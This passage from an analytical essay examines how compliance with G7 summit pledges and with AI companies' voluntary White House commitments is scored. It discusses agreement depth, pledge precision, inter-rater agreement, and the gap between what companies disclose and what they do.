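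They call an agreement deep if it requires governments to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Governments have little reason to cheat on a shallow agreement, so they comply even without penalties. A deeper one, such as a large cut in tariffs, offers bigger joint gains but a bigger reward for cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance could therefore mean that governments are cooperating a great deal or hardly at all.

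An invented example with two governments, in millions of dollars, shows the difference.

| | Planned before the pledge | Pledged | Spent | Pledge kept? | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 100 | 100 | 100 | Fully | 0 |
| Government B | 100 | 200 | 170 | Partly | 70 |

Government A has the higher compliance score, but only Government B changed its spending because of the pledge. Calculating the last column requires knowing what each government would have spent without the pledge, which a compliance score doesn't measure.

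The objection fits the Kananaskis pledges that scored a perfect +1.00. Leaders promised to take actions that support biodiversity, to "continue to work" with developing countries on infrastructure, to promote investment in quantum technology, and to strengthen border management. It is hard to imagine any of the eight members doing nothing on these subjects for a year, even without a summit.

However, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument does not show that such pledges are useless. A promise to sustain investment may protect a programme when a finance ministry is looking for cuts, in which case level spending is an effect of the pledge. Researchers could look for such effects by comparing actual spending with budget plans drafted before the summit, or by comparing G7 members with similar countries outside the group, such as Australia and South Korea. Neither method is conclusive, since a government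 that expects to make a pledge may adjust its plans in advance, and countries outside the G7 may copy its members.

### The roadmap that came last

The lowest score at Kananaskis, −0.38, went to one of the most specific pledges. The leaders promised to develop a roadmap for "standards-based markets" in critical minerals, which are needed for products such as batteries and chips. The roadmap was to set criteria for a minimum standard, strengthen traceability and involve industry, unions, Indigenous Peoples and several other groups. The leaders also promised to evaluate the possible effects on markets.

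The members published the G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) on 31 October, less than five months after the summit, but left the criteria to be developed later. Five members scored 0, and France, Germany and Japan scored −1. They all shared the roadmap, so the difference in scores presumably comes from what each did separately. Under the G7 text, "each member may take different actions" to make supply chains more secure.

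The other critical minerals pledge makes a good comparison because it involves the same members, subject and year. Leaders promised to "continue to support" responsible mining projects through partnerships and private investment. This pledge scored +0.63, one point higher than the roadmap. Seven of the eight members scored higher on this vaguer pledge, and Italy scored 0 on both.

Governments may break precise promises more often than vague ones, because a precise promise can fail in more identifiable ways. But the roadmap may also have scored badly because agreeing on criteria for a global market takes more than a year, or because the members have different commercial interests in minerals. Some vague pledges also did poorly, such as the promise to support countries with debt problems, which contains no amount or deadline and scored +0.13.

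Twenty cases are too few to separate these explanations. Only two pledges clearly contain a deadline or a defined product: the roadmap, and a pledge to align with commitments to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030, which scored +0.50. Those two average +0.06 and the other eighteen average +0.67, but almost all of the difference comes from the roadmap. Even if precision made no difference, there would be a one-in-ten chance that one of two pledges chosen in advance would score lowest of the 20. The group also chose the 20 pledges itself, so they may not represent the other 128.

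Scoring all 148 commitments for precision before scoring compliance, using something like the scale applied above to the AI summit declarations, would provide better evidence. Until someone does this, compliance rankings need careful reading, because a government can rank higher by promising less or by making its promises vaguer.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, before companies made their pledges at Seoul, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content.

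In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the original wording of the eight commitments. A company got 1 if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator, and 0 if not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using material published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

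The two researchers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores. Companies met the indicators in about 53 per cent of cases, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51. That is only moderate agreement, even though the questions were yes-or-no. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vaguely worded commitments. "Protecting children", for example, could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children off chatbots.

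Companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the averages for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and content provenance | 4 | 92% |
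| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows comes partly from the scoring. Content provenance means recording where an image or sound came from. Half of the companies had no models that produce images or sound, and they got full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged about 84 per cent. This resembles the problem of joint absence in the environmental study.

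Wang and colleagues give the average score for the commitment on model weights as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analytics company, which scores 100 per cent in their table but is listed in the text among eleven companies that scored 0. Wang and colleagues also note that promises about weights make little sense for companies that largely do not develop models.

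The gap between provenance and the security of model weights remains among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all of which develop advanced models. They average 100 per cent on provenance and 44 per cent on security, though Anthropic probably got its provenance marks by default. Meta scored 0 on security, and none of the six met all three security indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

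### What companies do and what they publish

Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would therefore get 0 for security, and a less secure company could get full marks by describing its measures. Publishing too much about security may also help thieves, so a careful company has some reason to accept a low score.

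Differences in disclosure probably explain some of the gap between provenance and security scores. A label on an image works only if other people can detect it, so companies have to be open about it. Many also follow a shared industry standard, which makes their participation easy to verify. Security measures work whether or not the public knows about them. But secrecy does not fully excuse the companies that scored 0, because at least one company met each of the three security indicators without revealing details that would help attackers.

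Companies' own claims of compliance cannot replace outside scoring. Salesforce said it rewarded people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point. Meta said it had shared information with others by publishing documents about its models. The researchers counted those documents towards public reporting, but required something beyond public disclosure for information sharing.

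Wang and colleagues were more generous about contradictory behaviour. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The G7 Research Group's scale includes −1 for acting against a commitment, but a scale of 0 and 1 cannot record this, so contradictory conduct could lower a government's score while leaving a company's unchanged.

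Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection applies here as well. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better, which would mean that the companies with the least to change were the most willing to sign.

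Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their results do not show whether signing changed anything. Applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and to similar companies that never signed, would help answer that question and would show whether the signatories' practices became more alike. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as completion, fit each company's role and require regular public reports. A company required to report within six months would have to explain what it had done for each promise, although it could still present old practices as new.

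### The Hiroshima code and its company reports

The G7 has already tried to fill the reporting gap. In 2023 it issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with 11 commitments covering subjects such as risk management, data protection, technical standards and transparency. Individual companies did not sign the code, as they had signed the White House commitments. In 2024, during Italy's presidency, the G7 developed a reporting framework for the code. Companies that volunteer answer a common set of questions, and the OECD, which runs the framework, publishes their answers.

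Companies are easier to compare when they answer a common questionnaire than when they publish separate blog posts and technical papers. For instance, researchers could apply the three White House indicators to the answers on security, since the code's sixth commitment also covers protecting model weights. If the same companies answered the same questions again, researchers could measure convergence on instruments by counting how many pairs of companies shared each safeguard at each date. They could compare settings, such as how often a company tests a model, only where the companies volunteered the figures.

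The set of companies would have to stay fixed, as with countries. A missing answer would need its own code, since the company may have the safeguard but prefer not to describe it. The answers are companies' own accounts, so they are mainly evidence of disclosure, and are evidence of conduct only if someone checks them.

Adding up scores from several schemes would also count some actions more than once, because the pledges overlap. Wang and colleagues praise an Anthropic web page that matches the company's actions to its promises, because it shows how one practice can serve several of them. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities can cite those tests under the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. That is sensible for the company, but a researcher who recorded three kept promises would be counting the same tests three times.
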